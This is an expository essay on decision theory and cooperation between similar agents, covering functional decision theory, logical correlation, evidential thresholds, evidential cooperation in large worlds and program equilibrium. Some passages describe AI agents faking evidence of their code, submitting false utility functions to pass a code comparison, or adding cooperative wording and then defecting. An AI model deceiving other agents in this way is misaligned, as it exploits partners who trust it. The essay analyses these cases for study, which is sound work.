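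Even one person's judgments of which algorithms are the same, made for one purpose, may not form an equivalence relation. Such a relation must be transitive, so if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each by inspection, and merging the stacks. Changing the stack size slightly hardly seems to create a new algorithm, yet a series of such changes turns merge sort, which starts with single papers, into insertion sort, which uses one large stack.

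The same thing happens if t in the paperclip program rises from 4 to 20 in steps of a tenth. Three of the 160 steps change one answer each, and the rest change none. The program cooperates when s is 7, 8, 9 or 10 at the start, but only when s is 10 at the end. If agents cooperate with any agent whose answers differ from theirs in no more than one case, A may cooperate with B, and B with C, while A and C defect against each other.

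The argument damages cooperation less than it may seem to. Blass and colleagues expect any useful notion of sameness to serve a particular purpose, and cooperation is one. The players need to know whether one player's output determines the other's, and they might be able to establish this without agreeing on what an algorithm is. However, functional decision theory states its condition in terms of whether the algorithms are the same.

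### The same function

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) say in *Functional Decision Theory* that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. If one calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, a working calculator on the other side of the world will show the same, even if its design is different. Functional decision theory, one of the logical theories, applies this to choices. An agent assumes that if its decision function had a different output, every system computing that function would produce that different output.

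The theory has to distinguish systems that compute or represent the agent's decision function from those that are only correlated with its choices. Yudkowsky's cat parasite doesn't run the agent's decision algorithm, so the agent ignores what petting a cat would indicate about infection. A twin or a predictor with an accurate model of the agent does compute or represent that function, so the agent should take this into account.

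Their decision function takes beliefs and goals as inputs and selects an action. Goals therefore play the same role as U in D(U, s), and the relabelling argument still has to connect the inputs of two agents with different goals. Read literally, the definition also doesn't distinguish between the lookup table's two histories. It counts the table as an implementation of the paperclip program's function even when the table was filled in by coin tosses and matches only by accident.

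Supposing that a function has a different output raises a further difficulty. If the paperclip program outputs C at s = 10, supposing that it outputs D there is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 equals 7337. Philosophers call conditionals that start from an impossibility *counterpossibles*. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) treats all implementations of a function as having the same output even under such suppositions. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* points out that proponents of functional decision theory admit they have no full account of how to reason about counterpossibles.

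### MacAskill's two calculators

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that there is often no fact about whether two physical devices run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign country that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not. For 2 + 2, the foreign calculator displays −4.

If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then outputs the negative of the answer, so it runs a different algorithm. But people in the foreign country may use the sign to mark positive numbers, in which case the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that both interpretations are consistent with the physical devices. If he is right, functional decision theory's recommendation in Newcomb's problem can depend on how the predictor's simulation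 is interpreted.

He adds that most theories of physical computation rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones, and that many such mappings can exist. Some part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as an agent's decision algorithm. The agent would then have to suppose that if it chose differently, the economy would be different too.

One commenter on MacAskill's post replied that the two calculators are clearly isomorphic, and that this is enough to make their algorithms the same. An agent and its simulation may give outputs in different languages, such as "two-box" and "deux boîtes", but the decision problem shows which outputs correspond. Differences in weight, speed or power consumption don't matter unless the decision problem depends on them.

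This reply works well for the inverted program. If its "D" is wired to the lever for cooperating, the inversion is only notation, and if it is wired to the lever for defecting, the program really makes the opposite move. The payoffs depend on the levers, so they determine how to interpret the labels, but not how to interpret the states inside a machine, which is where the example of the economy applies.

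Another reply is that other theories need facts about computation too. A commenter who had read MacAskill's draft said he needed such facts anyway to reason about which observer he might be. Anyone who thinks suffering depends on which computations a brain performs also needs them. The commenter agreed that the economy should not count as an implementation, and saw ruling it out as one of the main obstacles to a satisfactory account.

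*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a post from June 2026, repeats MacAskill's objection. One commenter replied that the two calculators count as running the same algorithm because knowing one's output helps in working out the other's. The commenter conceded that this test works only for programs that are hard enough to run for the shortcut to be worth noticing. An agent that is still deciding doesn't yet know its own output, so the test can at least help it find other instances of itself.

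The post had already argued that statistical information is not enough. Suppose a predictor looks only for a gene that is common among people who take both boxes. Learning what one's own algorithm does would then be evidence about the gene, and so about the prediction. Functional decision theory is supposed to ignore such correlations, and the post argues that counting them would make it a version of evidential decision theory.

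The commenter answered with an argument that relies on deduction. A player sits in a red room and its twin sits in a blue room. The twin's program is written in a programming language that differs only in swapping capital and small letters. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose the program cooperates in the player's situation, and consider the trace of that computation, which is the record of its steps.
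2. Swapping "red" and "blue" throughout gives another valid trace. The program therefore also cooperates in a blue room when its twin is in a red one.
3. Translating from one language to the other never changes what a program does, so the twin cooperates.

The same steps show that if the player defects, so does the twin.

This applies the relabelling argument to a computation instead of a game. It would also work for "paperclips" and "staples" if the payoffs had the same structure. But renaming cannot turn a computation with t = 4 into one with t = 5. For programs that are merely similar, the post's question of what it means for one output to depend on the other, if not that they are correlated, remains open.

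### Measuring similarity by degrees

MacAskill also objected to the sharp boundary between computing the same function and being correlated. Tiny changes could gradually make a process more like a predictor, and at some point the theory's recommendation would suddenly switch. Several commenters replied that good decisions often switch suddenly. For example, if one hotel's price rises gradually, a traveller will at some point switch to another. Even so, an agent that meets imperfect copies of itself needs some way to judge how much evidence its choice gives about theirs.

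The post *Logical Correlation* tries to define a measure of this kind. It considers programs that run on a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Write o₁ and o₂ for the final tapes of two programs, and dist for a measure of how much two strings of symbols differ. The post's simpler formula amounts to:

L = dist(o₁, o₂) + 1 − e^(−T)

T is the sum of the differences between the two tapes, compared step by step backwards from the last step, with a discount factor that gives less weight to earlier steps. A lower L means a closer logical correlation, and two programs with identical traces score 0. Since e^(−T) lies between 0 and 1, programs with the same output score below 1. If dist counts the symbols that differ, programs with different outputs score at least 1.

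At s = 10, the renamed program scores 0 against the paperclip program, assuming that variable names don't appear on the tape. The lookup table scores between 0 and 1, and so does the staple program, because it stores a different value of t. The inverted program scores more than 1 even if its tape is identical until the final symbol. *Logical Correlation* notes a similar problem. A program that runs another program and then flips every bit of the result seems more under the other's control than one that reaches the same result by a different route. The paper provisionally accepts the formula's ranking.

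The author gave other reasons for thinking the formula too naive. If one program mirrors another, moving left wherever the other moves right, the two are intuitively almost the same, but their tapes look very different. The formula also does not account for which states influence which, and it requires running both programs.

A more elaborate version uses Shapley values, which divide credit for a joint result among the members of a group by averaging what each adds across all possible subgroups. Here the members are the cells of the tape at a given moment, and a subgroup is a set of cells whose bits are flipped before the program continues. A cell's Shapley value measures how much flipping its bit affects one chosen bit of the output. The measure compares the two programs' profiles of these values at each step, backwards from the end, and adds a penalty if their output bits differ.

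To handle mirror images, the measure first rearranges the cells of one tape to match the other as closely as possible, using the same rearrangement at every step. The author thought this too permissive, because some rearrangements make different programs look similar. Penalising complicated rearrangements would also penalise the mirror image, which needs many swaps. The measure still fails when two programs do the same work in a different order. If one computes the left half of its output first and the other computes the right half first, they score poorly however similar their methods are. The calculation also becomes very large, since twenty cells already have more than a million subgroups.

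The author also considered mutual information, which here would measure how much knowing one program's history reduces uncertainty about the other's. Calculating it would mean running both programs from many different tapes. That would compare them across a range of inputs, whereas the author wanted to compare them as fixed objects.

If we compare only outputs and treat all eleven values of s as equally likely, the paperclip program and an exact copy share about 0.95 bits of mutual information. The staple program shares only 0.55 bits with the paperclip program, although they disagree on just one input. The rock shares none, as it should. But the inverted program also scores 0.95, because mutual information doesn't show whether two outputs agree or are opposites. One commenter on the post asked why logical correlation should be a distance at all, since ordinary correlations can be positive,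 negative or zero. With the inverted program, whether to cooperate depends on the sign.

The post's other suggestion is to turn each program into a causal graph and count the changes needed to convert one graph into the other. A commenter proposed building the graph from a more abstract description of the program's logic, which might ignore mirror images and the order of independent steps. This leaves the earlier problem of choosing the level of description. The post doesn't test any of its measures on agents playing a game, or specify how a score should affect a player's choice. Later work on difference signals, which are numbers programs receive showing how different they are from each other, assumes such a measure and studies what players can do with it.

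### Agreeing to follow a third program

Another commenter on *Logical Correlation* thought the whole approach was mistaken, because programs almost never control one another. On this view, two programs coordinate by agreeing to follow the decisions of the same third program, which the commenter called a "contract". The agents can define the contract because they see each other's code, and they sign it by deciding to do whatever it turns out to output.

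The paperclip and staple maximisers could use a contract that outputs "both cooperate" in any prisoner's dilemma between agents that have signed it. Each would add an instruction to follow the contract if the other has signed. Everything else could differ, including their goals, their payoffs and the way they normally make decisions. Identical text then becomes a reasonable test, because only the contract has to match, and it can be short. CliqueBot is in effect the extreme case, where the contract is the entire program.

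The commenter suggested that agents may follow many contracts at once, such as social norms, each with a small influence on their behaviour. The idea could also apply to prediction. Arithmetic determines both what a calculator displays and what a person who knows arithmetic expects it to display, so the two agree without either controlling the other. The commenter thought that some computations inside deep learning models are related to the models' surroundings in this way.

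Contracts make it less important to measure the similarity of whole agents, but each agent still has to find out whether the other has signed. A program can include a line that mentions the contract and a later line that overrides it, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for checking what an arbitrary program will do. The agents also need a reason to sign the same contract. The staple maximiser has more to gain from defecting alone, so it might propose a contract that lets it do so some of the time.

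## Judging similarity without seeing the code

The paperclip maximiser's program in the last section reads a number s, which is how many times out of ten the other player can be expected to make the same move. Players who can't read each other's code have to estimate s from indirect evidence, such as who built the other player, how it has behaved before, or the mere fact that it faces the same problem. The payoffs determine how strong this evidence has to be.

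### How much correlation is enough

Take a player that reasons evidentially. Write a for the probability that the other player cooperates if this player cooperates, and b for the probability that the other cooperates if this player defects. With the standard payoffs, cooperating is worth 3a and defecting is worth 4b + (1 − b) = 3b + 1. The player should therefore cooperate when

a − b > 1/3.

The difference a − b is the correlation that matters for this decision. It is 1 for an exact copy, 0 for a rock with "cooperate" written on it, and −1 for the inverted program. The threshold is one-third because cooperating always lowers the player's payoff by 1, while the other player's cooperation always raises it by 3.

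Whether a player should cooperate depends on how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if this player cooperates than if it defects. If the other player will cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever this player does, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 3.7. Cooperating can be the better choice even when the other player will probably defect. If the other player will cooperate with probability 0.4 if this player cooperates and 0 if it defects, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting only 1.

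If the two players match with probability r whichever move this player makes, a equals r and b equals 1 − r. The difference a − b is 2r − 1, which exceeds one-third when r is above two-thirds. Lewis's formula gives the same threshold for reliability, and this threshold is why the paperclip program needs s to be at least 7.

In an appendix to his work on superrational cooperation, Jim Buhler reaches the same threshold by assuming that two players' decisions are either fully linked or not linked at all. He calls linked players "decision-entangled". Let α be the probability that they are linked, and Γ the probability that the other player cooperates if they are not. Then a = α + Γ(1 − α) and b = Γ(1 − α), so the difference is α, and the player should cooperate when α is above one-third. Γ cancels, so the player doesn't need to estimate what an unlinked opponent would do.

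That convenience depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but 1 against a defector, so the player has to estimate how likely an unlinked opponent is to cooperate. The condition becomes α > (Γ + 1)/(Γ + 3). The threshold stays at one-third if an unlinked opponent would certainly defect, but rises to one-half if it would certainly cooperate.

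### When one player needs more correlation than the other

The uneven game described earlier gave the staple maximiser payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0. Halving them gives 2.5 for defecting alone, 1.5 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. In these units the staple maximiser loses 1 by cooperating, as the paperclip maximiser does, but gains only 1.5 from the other's cooperation. Its threshold is therefore 1/1.5, or two-thirds.

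| | Cost of cooperating | Benefit if the other cooperates | Correlation needed | Matching probability needed | Choice at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip maximiser** | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Cooperate |
| **Staple maximiser** | 1 | 1.5 | 2/3 | 5/6 | Defect |

Suppose both agents look at the same evidence and estimate the correlation at 0.5. The paperclip maximiser cooperates, the staple maximiser defects, and the paperclip maximiser gets nothing.

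Both agents follow the rule "cooperate if the correlation exceeds your threshold", and at an estimate of 0.5 this rule gives them different moves. Either agent can work this out in advance. Once the paperclip maximiser does, it expects the staple maximiser to defect regardless of what the paperclip maximiser does. Its estimate of the correlation then falls towards zero, and it defects too. The same problem arises for any initial estimate between one-third and two-thirds, but not for one of 0.8, which exceeds both thresholds.

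The coarse rule from earlier, which ignores the exact payoffs, would make the moves match again. But at a correlation of 0.5 the staple maximiser expects to lose 0.25 by cooperating, so it has a reason to prefer a finer rule.

Sylvester Kollin mentions another solution in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*. The agents could choose a policy for both seats as if they didn't yet know which seat they would occupy, which makes the larger game symmetric. Whether this works here depends on the units in which the two kinds of payoff are added. In the units of the table, an agent equally likely to be in either seat gives up 1 for an average benefit of 2.25, so its threshold is about 0.44 and a correlation of 0.5 is enough. With the original staple payoffs, it gives up 1.5 on average for a benefit of 3, so its threshold is exactly 0.5 and cooperating at that correlation brings no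 gain.

### How people respond to similarity

The psychologist Ilan Fischer proposed in 2009 that people apply something like the matching rule. In his theory, a player has a subjective sense of how similar the opponent is, which it treats as the probability that they will make the same move. It cooperates when this probability exceeds a threshold set by the payoffs. Write T for the payoff to a lone defector, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for a lone cooperator. The threshold is

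(T − S) / (T − S + R − P).

For the standard payoffs this is 4/6, again two-thirds. Raising T to 5 gives 5/7, or about 0.71. The two players' perceptions needn't agree or be accurate.

One experiment tested the theory on 215 undergraduates. It varied both the payoffs and how similar the participants took their opponents to be. The percentages who cooperated were as follows:

| Similarity threshold of the game | Low perceived similarity | High perceived similarity |
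|---|---|---|
| **0.63** | 33% | 59% |
| **0.80** | 25% | 34% |

Both factors changed cooperation in the predicted direction. Averaged over the two games, cooperation rose from 29% to 47% with greater similarity. A further manipulation of similarity also raised cooperation, from 67% to 80% in a game with a lower threshold and from 40% to 70% in one with a higher threshold. Here similarity had the larger effect in the higher-threshold game, whereas in the table it had the larger effect in the lower-threshold game.

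These results are hard to explain if the participants cared only about their own money and reasoned causally, since such players would defect in every cell. But the results don't show that the participants reasoned evidentially. People may be kinder to those who resemble them, in which case their true payoffs differed from the stated ones. Or they may expect similar people to be nicer in general, which raises both a and b and gives no evidential reason to cooperate. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to ask each participant what the opponent would do if the participant cooperated and if the participant defected.

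*Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) compared four games that differed only in the payoff for mutual cooperation, with each participant playing once. Cooperation rose from 23% to 60% as that payoff increased. Fischer's theory predicts this rise, because a higher payoff for mutual cooperation lowers his threshold. But participants also expected more cooperation in the games with higher cooperation rates, so a desire to return an expected favour could also explain the result.

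### What the evidence has to establish

A sense of similarity can rest on almost anything, including a shared accent. Buhler tried to say which similarities two players would need before their decisions were linked, and proposed three conditions:

- **Compatible decision theories.** An evidential reasoner and a causal one will make different moves even if someone has told both that they are linked.
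- **Linked ways of forming beliefs.** In the situation at hand, the two players would reach similar beliefs from similar evidence, and neither can change its way of forming beliefs on its own.
- **Compatible evidence.** The players have seen things that lead them to similar conclusions about each other.

Two of Buhler's characters, John and Arif, show why the first condition isn't enough. Both follow evidential decision theory, but John believes that their decisions are linked and Arif doesn't. So John cooperates and Arif defects, which means their decisions weren't linked after all. Even meeting all three conditions doesn't guarantee cooperation, because a causal decision theorist and a perfect copy meet all three and both defect. Buhler therefore adds that players must give enough weight to superrationality, meaning that they count the link as a reason to cooperate.

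Oesterheld objected that the second and third conditions are unnecessary. He imagined that Alice and Bob use completely different methods and evidence but happen to arrive at the same beliefs, including the belief that they have the same beliefs and decision algorithm. If that algorithm is evidential or functional decision theory, it outputs cooperation for both, regardless of how they formed their beliefs. Oesterheld agreed, however, that in practice players would rarely reach the right beliefs without similar methods and evidence.

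Buhler replied that two players don't become linked by believing they are. Bob might be a program that always cooperates, like Soares's rock. If Alice cooperated because she believed they were linked, her belief would be false, and she would get 1 less than if she had defected.

Buhler's example differs from Oesterheld's because a program that always cooperates doesn't run Alice's algorithm. In Oesterheld's example, both players apply the same procedure to the same beliefs, so its output determines both moves, as it does for exact copies. Oesterheld seems to be right about what makes the moves match, but Buhler's conditions are a more useful guide to what Alice should look for. She can't observe Bob's beliefs, and if they matched hers only by coincidence, as in Oesterheld's example, she would have no reason to think they did. She would have a reason if she knew that Bob had similar training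 and had seen similar evidence.

### Whether an estimate can be checked

Suppose a player has cooperated in a long series of one-shot games against similar opponents, and 90% of them cooperated too. It has a good estimate of a, but because it has never defected, its record gives no estimate of b. If b is 0.5, the correlation is 0.4 and cooperating was right. If b is 0.7, the correlation is 0.2 and the player should have defected. Watching other players defect would help only if their defections were as informative about the opponents as this player's own would be.

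A perfect record of matching moves does not show that two agents are similar. Oesterheld points out that if two similar agents make the same decision every time, their decisions are uncorrelated in the resulting data, because neither ever varies. A player that always cooperates would see the same record against an exact copy of itself as against an object that can only cooperate.

Martín Soto concludes more generally that there may be no correct value for such a correlation. He considers two agents that know each other's algorithms but can't work out what they will output. Each relies on rules of thumb learnt from experience with mathematics and other programs. An agent revises these rules when they wrongly predict what an algorithm does. But the prediction "if I defect, the other will defect" is tested only if the agent defects. If it doesn't, the prediction is a counterpossible and can't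 be checked. Two agents could therefore agree on every fact they can check and still disagree about how closely their choices are correlated.

In Soto's example, Alice considers making a commitment that she hopes will encourage Bob to cooperate. She decides against it because her rules of thumb lead her to expect that he would react badly. Bob expected her to make the commitment and would have reciprocated, so they miss a chance to cooperate. Bob learns that he was wrong about what Alice would do, but neither finds out who was right about how he would have responded, and the same thing can happen repeatedly.

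Talking might not be enough for agents to judge how similar they are. If Alice says "if you say coconut, I will cooperate", Bob learns that her algorithm produces that sentence in this situation, but he still needs his own rules of thumb to judge what she would do if he said it. Agents can also make a random move now and then and see what happens. This gives them some feedback, but it can disrupt existing cooperation. Random moves are less useful in a single game between players who can't observe each other. If a coin toss makes one player defect, this reveals little about what the other would have done had the first player defected deliberately, because the other's choice doesn't depend on the coin.

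Soto doesn't expect this problem to rule out coordination. Accurate rules of thumb may resemble one another, and experience strongly supports the belief that a near copy will do the same thing. He estimated about a 20% chance that superintelligent agents would fail to coordinate for this reason, assuming coordination was all they wanted. His argument matters most for agents that are only loosely similar, because small differences in judgement could put them on opposite sides of a threshold.

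### Near copies and logical decision theories

An evidential reasoner can use a correlation of any size, if it has an estimate of that correlation. A logical reasoner first has to decide whether the other player runs the same algorithm, and Kollin argues that this makes agents using functional decision theory defect against most near copies.

His argument starts from the fact that real agents have limited computing power, so they only approximate their decision theory, using samples, shortcuts and rules of thumb. Two agents will probably do this differently, in which case they run different algorithms. Under the standard version of the theory, each agent supposes that its own algorithm has a different output and asks what would follow. The other agent's algorithm doesn't depend on this output, so the other's move stays fixed and defecting gains 1. This reasoning leaves out the correlation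 between the agents' moves, which exists because both approximate the same ideal theory. Agents using a version based on conditional probabilities take the correlation into account and cooperate if it is high enough.

The two agents might be running the same approximation, but with the standard payoffs, the chance of this would have to be above one-third to justify cooperation. Kollin thinks it would be far lower, because a theory can be approximated in many ways and any difference is enough to break the link between their choices.

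Another reply is that agents might approximate the theory only in difficult cases and follow it exactly in simple ones, such as the prisoner's dilemma against a twin. Kollin answers that both agents would have to draw the line between simple and difficult cases in exactly the same place. He treats an algorithm as a complete table of situations and actions, so a difference in one row makes it a different algorithm. By this strict standard, the staple and paperclip programs are different algorithms even though both cooperate at s = 10. If only the row for the current game counted, most of the difficulty would disappear. Kollin considers this too, but doubts that real agents could divide up all possible situations so finely, or that they follow the ideal theory in any situation that matters.

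He also discusses agents that know their approximations derive from the same ideal theory, and that each act as if their choice partly controlled the other's through that theory. They would cooperate, but he isn't sure they would be justified in thinking they had this control.

Two developers might give their AI systems slightly different starting principles and let the systems improve themselves. By the time the systems met, the correlation between them could be too low for even the conditional version to recommend cooperation. Kollin's objection is thus strongest against one way of stating functional decision theory. The theory's supporters probably intend it to cooperate with near copies, but they have not said precisely how.

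### Cooperation with agents that nobody can observe

Oesterheld's 2017 proposal applies this reasoning to agents that cannot inspect one another. The universe may be so large that it contains many civilisations that can never affect one another. Some of their inhabitants presumably reason about decisions much as people on Earth do but care about different things. Oesterheld calls cooperation among such agents *multiverse-wide superrationality*, and later writers call it *evidential cooperation in large worlds*.

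In Oesterheld's example, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can either reduce suffering slightly more, which is worth 1 by its own values, or create a flourishing society, which is worth 100 to distant agents with other values. Elsewhere, an agent that cares about art lives in a world already full of interesting things but with a great deal of suffering that it could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, the first agent's decision to help other values is evidence that the second does the same, in which case each gives up little and gains a lot.

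An agent in this scheme doesn't have to identify a particular partner. It helps whichever values it is well placed to help, and takes its own choice as evidence of what everyone who reasons as it does will choose. The agents it helps may be unable to help it in return, while other agents, which it can't help, promote its values.

When many agents take part, cooperating can be worthwhile even if an agent's choice is only weakly correlated with each of the others' choices. Oesterheld adapts Hofstadter's experiment into a game in which each of 20 players can either give $2 to every other player or take $5. If everyone gives, each player gets $38, and if everyone takes, each gets $5. A player who gives gives up $5, so giving pays if it raises the expected number of givers among the other 19 by more than 2.5, for which a correlation of about 0.13 with each of them is enough.

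Being unable to observe the others even helps agents cooperate. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who knows from long experience how people answer, and who tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will take the money. The player's own choice then gives it almost no further evidence about theirs. Taking would earn the player $7 and giving $2, so it takes the money. But the postal worker tells everyone something similar, so nearly everyone takes. The information would help a player who alone received it, but it harms the group when everyone does. Distant civilisations can't send one another such information. On Earth, people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices, which is why Oesterheld thinks superrationality has few implications here. A player could also protect itself by settling on a policy before hearing the prediction, as updateless decision theory recommends.

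The proposal requires an agent to care about what happens in places it can never reach and to have some idea of what distant agents value. Oesterheld suggests studying how evolution and culture shape values, which he expects to yield at least weak evidence. If the universe is infinite, its total value may be infinite whatever anyone does, which makes it hard to say that any act improves it. A causal decision theorist also has no reason to take part. It might commit in advance to cooperating with future copies of itself, but that commitment wouldn't extend to agents that were never copied from it.

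The most serious difficulty is judging whether an agent's choice is correlated with the choices of agents that have different values. Suppose a paperclip maximiser cares about paperclips everywhere, in a universe where a fifth of all agents share its goal. The agents play the standard game in random pairs, and each player's payoff is in its favourite product. Each correlated agent that cooperates loses 1 unit, and its partner gains 3. The partner wants paperclips a fifth of the time, so the average gain is 0.6 paperclips. Cooperation increases the expected number of paperclips if the correlated agents have the same mix of goals as everyone else, because the average loss is then 0.2, but reduces it if they are all paperclip maximisers, because the loss is then 1.

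So the scheme works only if ways of deciding are spread fairly evenly across goals. Oesterheld argues that they are, because how well an agent reasons barely limits what it wants. But if an agent's values affect which decision theory it accepts, a possibility raised in the earlier discussion of civilisations, the agents whose decisions correlate with its own will share its goals more often than average, and the gains from cooperation will be smaller. Kollin's and Soto's doubts also apply here, because distant agents will be imperfect copies at best and cannot compare their estimates.

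### Defectors that look like cooperators

When agents meet, one may profit by appearing similar to the other, a problem that distant agents don't face. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, asked what evidence one AI could use to infer another's code if the other could fake that evidence almost perfectly. His example was two AIs from different planets meeting in space. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who expects strangers to defect is already guessing how they decide, and that such guesses can reveal a link between their decisions as well as rule one out. His reply doesn't solve the problem of an agent that fakes the signs of a link.

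In Dai's main example, most agents in a population follow a logical decision theory and a few follow causal decision theory. The agents can't tell which are which, and they play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in random pairs. Suppose 90% are logical and cooperate. Each meets another cooperator nine times in ten, for an average payoff of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The causal agents, who defect, average 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7.

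The cooperators are acting correctly by their own standards. If their shared procedure led them to defect, everyone would get 1. When a fraction f of the population runs that procedure, cooperating gives each of them 3f, which is more than 1 as long as f is above one-third. But the causal reasoners always get exactly 1 more than the cooperators, and they have no reason to change. A causal reasoner that adopted the majority's theory would see its average fall from 3.7 to about 2.7.

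The arrangement also may not last. If each group grows in proportion to its payoffs, the defectors' share rises from 10% to about 13% in one generation and 17% in the next. Once the cooperators fall to a third of the population, they no longer have a reason to cooperate. Dai concluded that when defectors can use their gains to multiply, logical agents should cooperate only if almost everyone shares their theory.

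Several people answered that the advantage comes from belonging to a small group rather than from reasoning causally. Suppose all the agents follow the same logical theory, but 99% sit in blue rooms and 1% in red ones. Those in red rooms could reason that they can defect without making the majority defect. Dai replied that if the proportions were reversed, with 90% causal reasoners and 10% logical ones, everyone would defect and get 1, so the logical minority would gain nothing from being small. Agents could also refuse to let room colour affect their policy, in which case those in red rooms would cooperate like everyone else.

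Another suggestion is that the logical agents all defect to discourage anyone from creating causal reasoners. This might influence a designer choosing which agent to build, but it would have no effect on a random mutation, and in the meantime it would reduce everyone's payoff to 1.

Most of the causal reasoners' advantage depends on not being recognised. If the logical agents could recognise them, the logical agents would defect against them and cooperate with one another, averaging 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, while the causal reasoners would get 1 from everyone. The causal reasoners would then have a causal reason to adopt the other theory, if they could show they had done so. Yudkowsky described such an agent changing its own code at seven in the morning. It would cooperate with players who had read its code after seven, since the change could affect what they did, and continue to defect against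 everyone else.

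## Comparing code and simulating the other program

When players can read one another's code, as in Yudkowsky's last example, choosing a program is itself a strategic decision. Game theorists study such situations as *program games*.

### Submitting a program instead of a move

In a program game, the players of an ordinary game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, each submit a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other program's text as input and outputs a move, or a probability for each move. The players then get the payoffs that the original game gives for those moves. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

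Tennenholtz (2004) named the concept and gave it its standard form in *Program Equilibrium*. Preston McAfee had described the setting in 1984, and *Program equilibrium* by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) credits J. V. Howard's 1988 article with introducing the idea. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each submit a program that decides whether to open some private disk space to the public, and one computer runs both programs. He uses a language without loops so that every program finishes, because a program that never finished would leave the payoffs undefined. Anyone who submits a faulty program gets a very bad payoff.

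Here, people submit programs that play the game for them. In an interview with Filan (2026) in *49*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Oesterheld distinguishes what a program should do when others are reading and simulating it from what code a person should submit. The first question is a problem for decision theory, and he considers the second less philosophical. A causal decision theorist can answer the second question in the usual way, because the other program takes the submitted code as input, so the code causally affects that program's move. Someone who agrees with Lewis that a player should defect against its copy can still submit a program that cooperates.

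The programs only follow their instructions, so they don't have to maximise anything. The players don't need to share a utility function either, because each judges a pair of programs by its own payoffs. The paperclip and staple maximisers can therefore play a program game.

### CliqueBot

McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz each described essentially the same cooperative program, which later writers call CliqueBot:

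1. Compare the other program's text with this program's own text.
2. If they are identical, output C. Otherwise output D.

The first step requires the program to refer to its own text. Tennenholtz's language has a built-in term for each player's program, and he traces the idea to John von Neumann, who pointed out that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read. Without a built-in term, a program can store a template, which is its own text with a gap where the template belongs. When the program runs, it inserts a copy of the template into the gap to produce its full text. Programmers call this technique *quining*. It avoids storing a complete quotation of the program inside itself, which is impossible because that quotation would have to contain another, and so on for ever.

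Suppose the staple maximiser submits CliqueBot. If the paperclip maximiser submits it too, both programs cooperate and the paperclip maximiser gets 3. If the paperclip maximiser submits any other text, the staple maximiser's program defects, and the paperclip maximiser gets at most 1. The staple maximiser faces the same choice, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Reading code makes stable cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. Neither agent can get more than 1 against such a program.

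Cooperation fails if the two texts differ by even one character, such as an extra space, because both programs then find a mismatch and defect. Oesterheld gives the example of a player who writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if the programs are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect". Each version cooperates with exact copies of itself, but the two defect against each other. Players who can talk beforehand may agree on a text, but players who write long programs independently, perhaps years apart, are unlikely to produce the same one.

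Looser comparisons of text are easier to pass but easier to fool. Filan took part in a tournament in which many programs searched the opponent's code for a string that, taken alone, would mean "I will cooperate with you". Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament, in about 2014, where programs looked for particular words, and he thought the winning program contained those words and defected anyway. CliqueBot avoids this problem because a program with exactly the same text also has the same instructions.

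### When the code contains the goal

CliqueBot's code doesn't include a utility function, but a program that also does other work for its owner might. If one maximiser's program contains the line "goal = paperclips" and the other's contains "goal = staples", that difference alone makes both defect, even if neither uses its goal to choose a move.

One repair is to delete the goal line from both texts before comparing them. This works only if matching programs cooperate whatever the line contains. Suppose that, after a match, the shared code uses the stated goal to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The staple maximiser could enter a false utility function that ranks mutual defection higher. Its program would pass the comparison and defect while the paperclip maximiser's program cooperated, and the staple maximiser would get 4. The comparison can leave out only those parts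 of the text that have no effect on the move after a match.

Tennenholtz's construction avoids the problem by giving both players one text that assigns a role to each. The computer tells each program which player it is acting for, so the player's number doesn't have to appear in the text. In the earlier example of two doctors who disagree about an epidemic, both could submit this program:

1. If the other program's text differs from this one, order malaria medicine for player 1 or bird-flu medicine for player 2.
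2. Otherwise, order bird-flu medicine for player 1 or malaria medicine for player 2.

The two programs have identical texts but order different medicines, as cooperation requires in this case. The program itself now contains the relabelling that pairs one doctor's acts with the other's. The doctors must submit the same text, but they don't have to reason alike or believe the same things. The program is a short version of the "contract" described earlier, and it includes a penalty for not signing.

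### Which outcomes text comparison can sustain

The same construction works for many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. A player's *minimax payoff* is the most it can get when the other player tries to give it as little as possible. In the standard prisoner's dilemma this is 1, because the other player can defect and the best reply is to defect too.

Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce a pair of expected payoffs if and only if some pair of strategies, possibly randomized, produces those payoffs and each player gets at least its minimax payoff. Economists call this a *folk theorem*, after similar results for repeated games.

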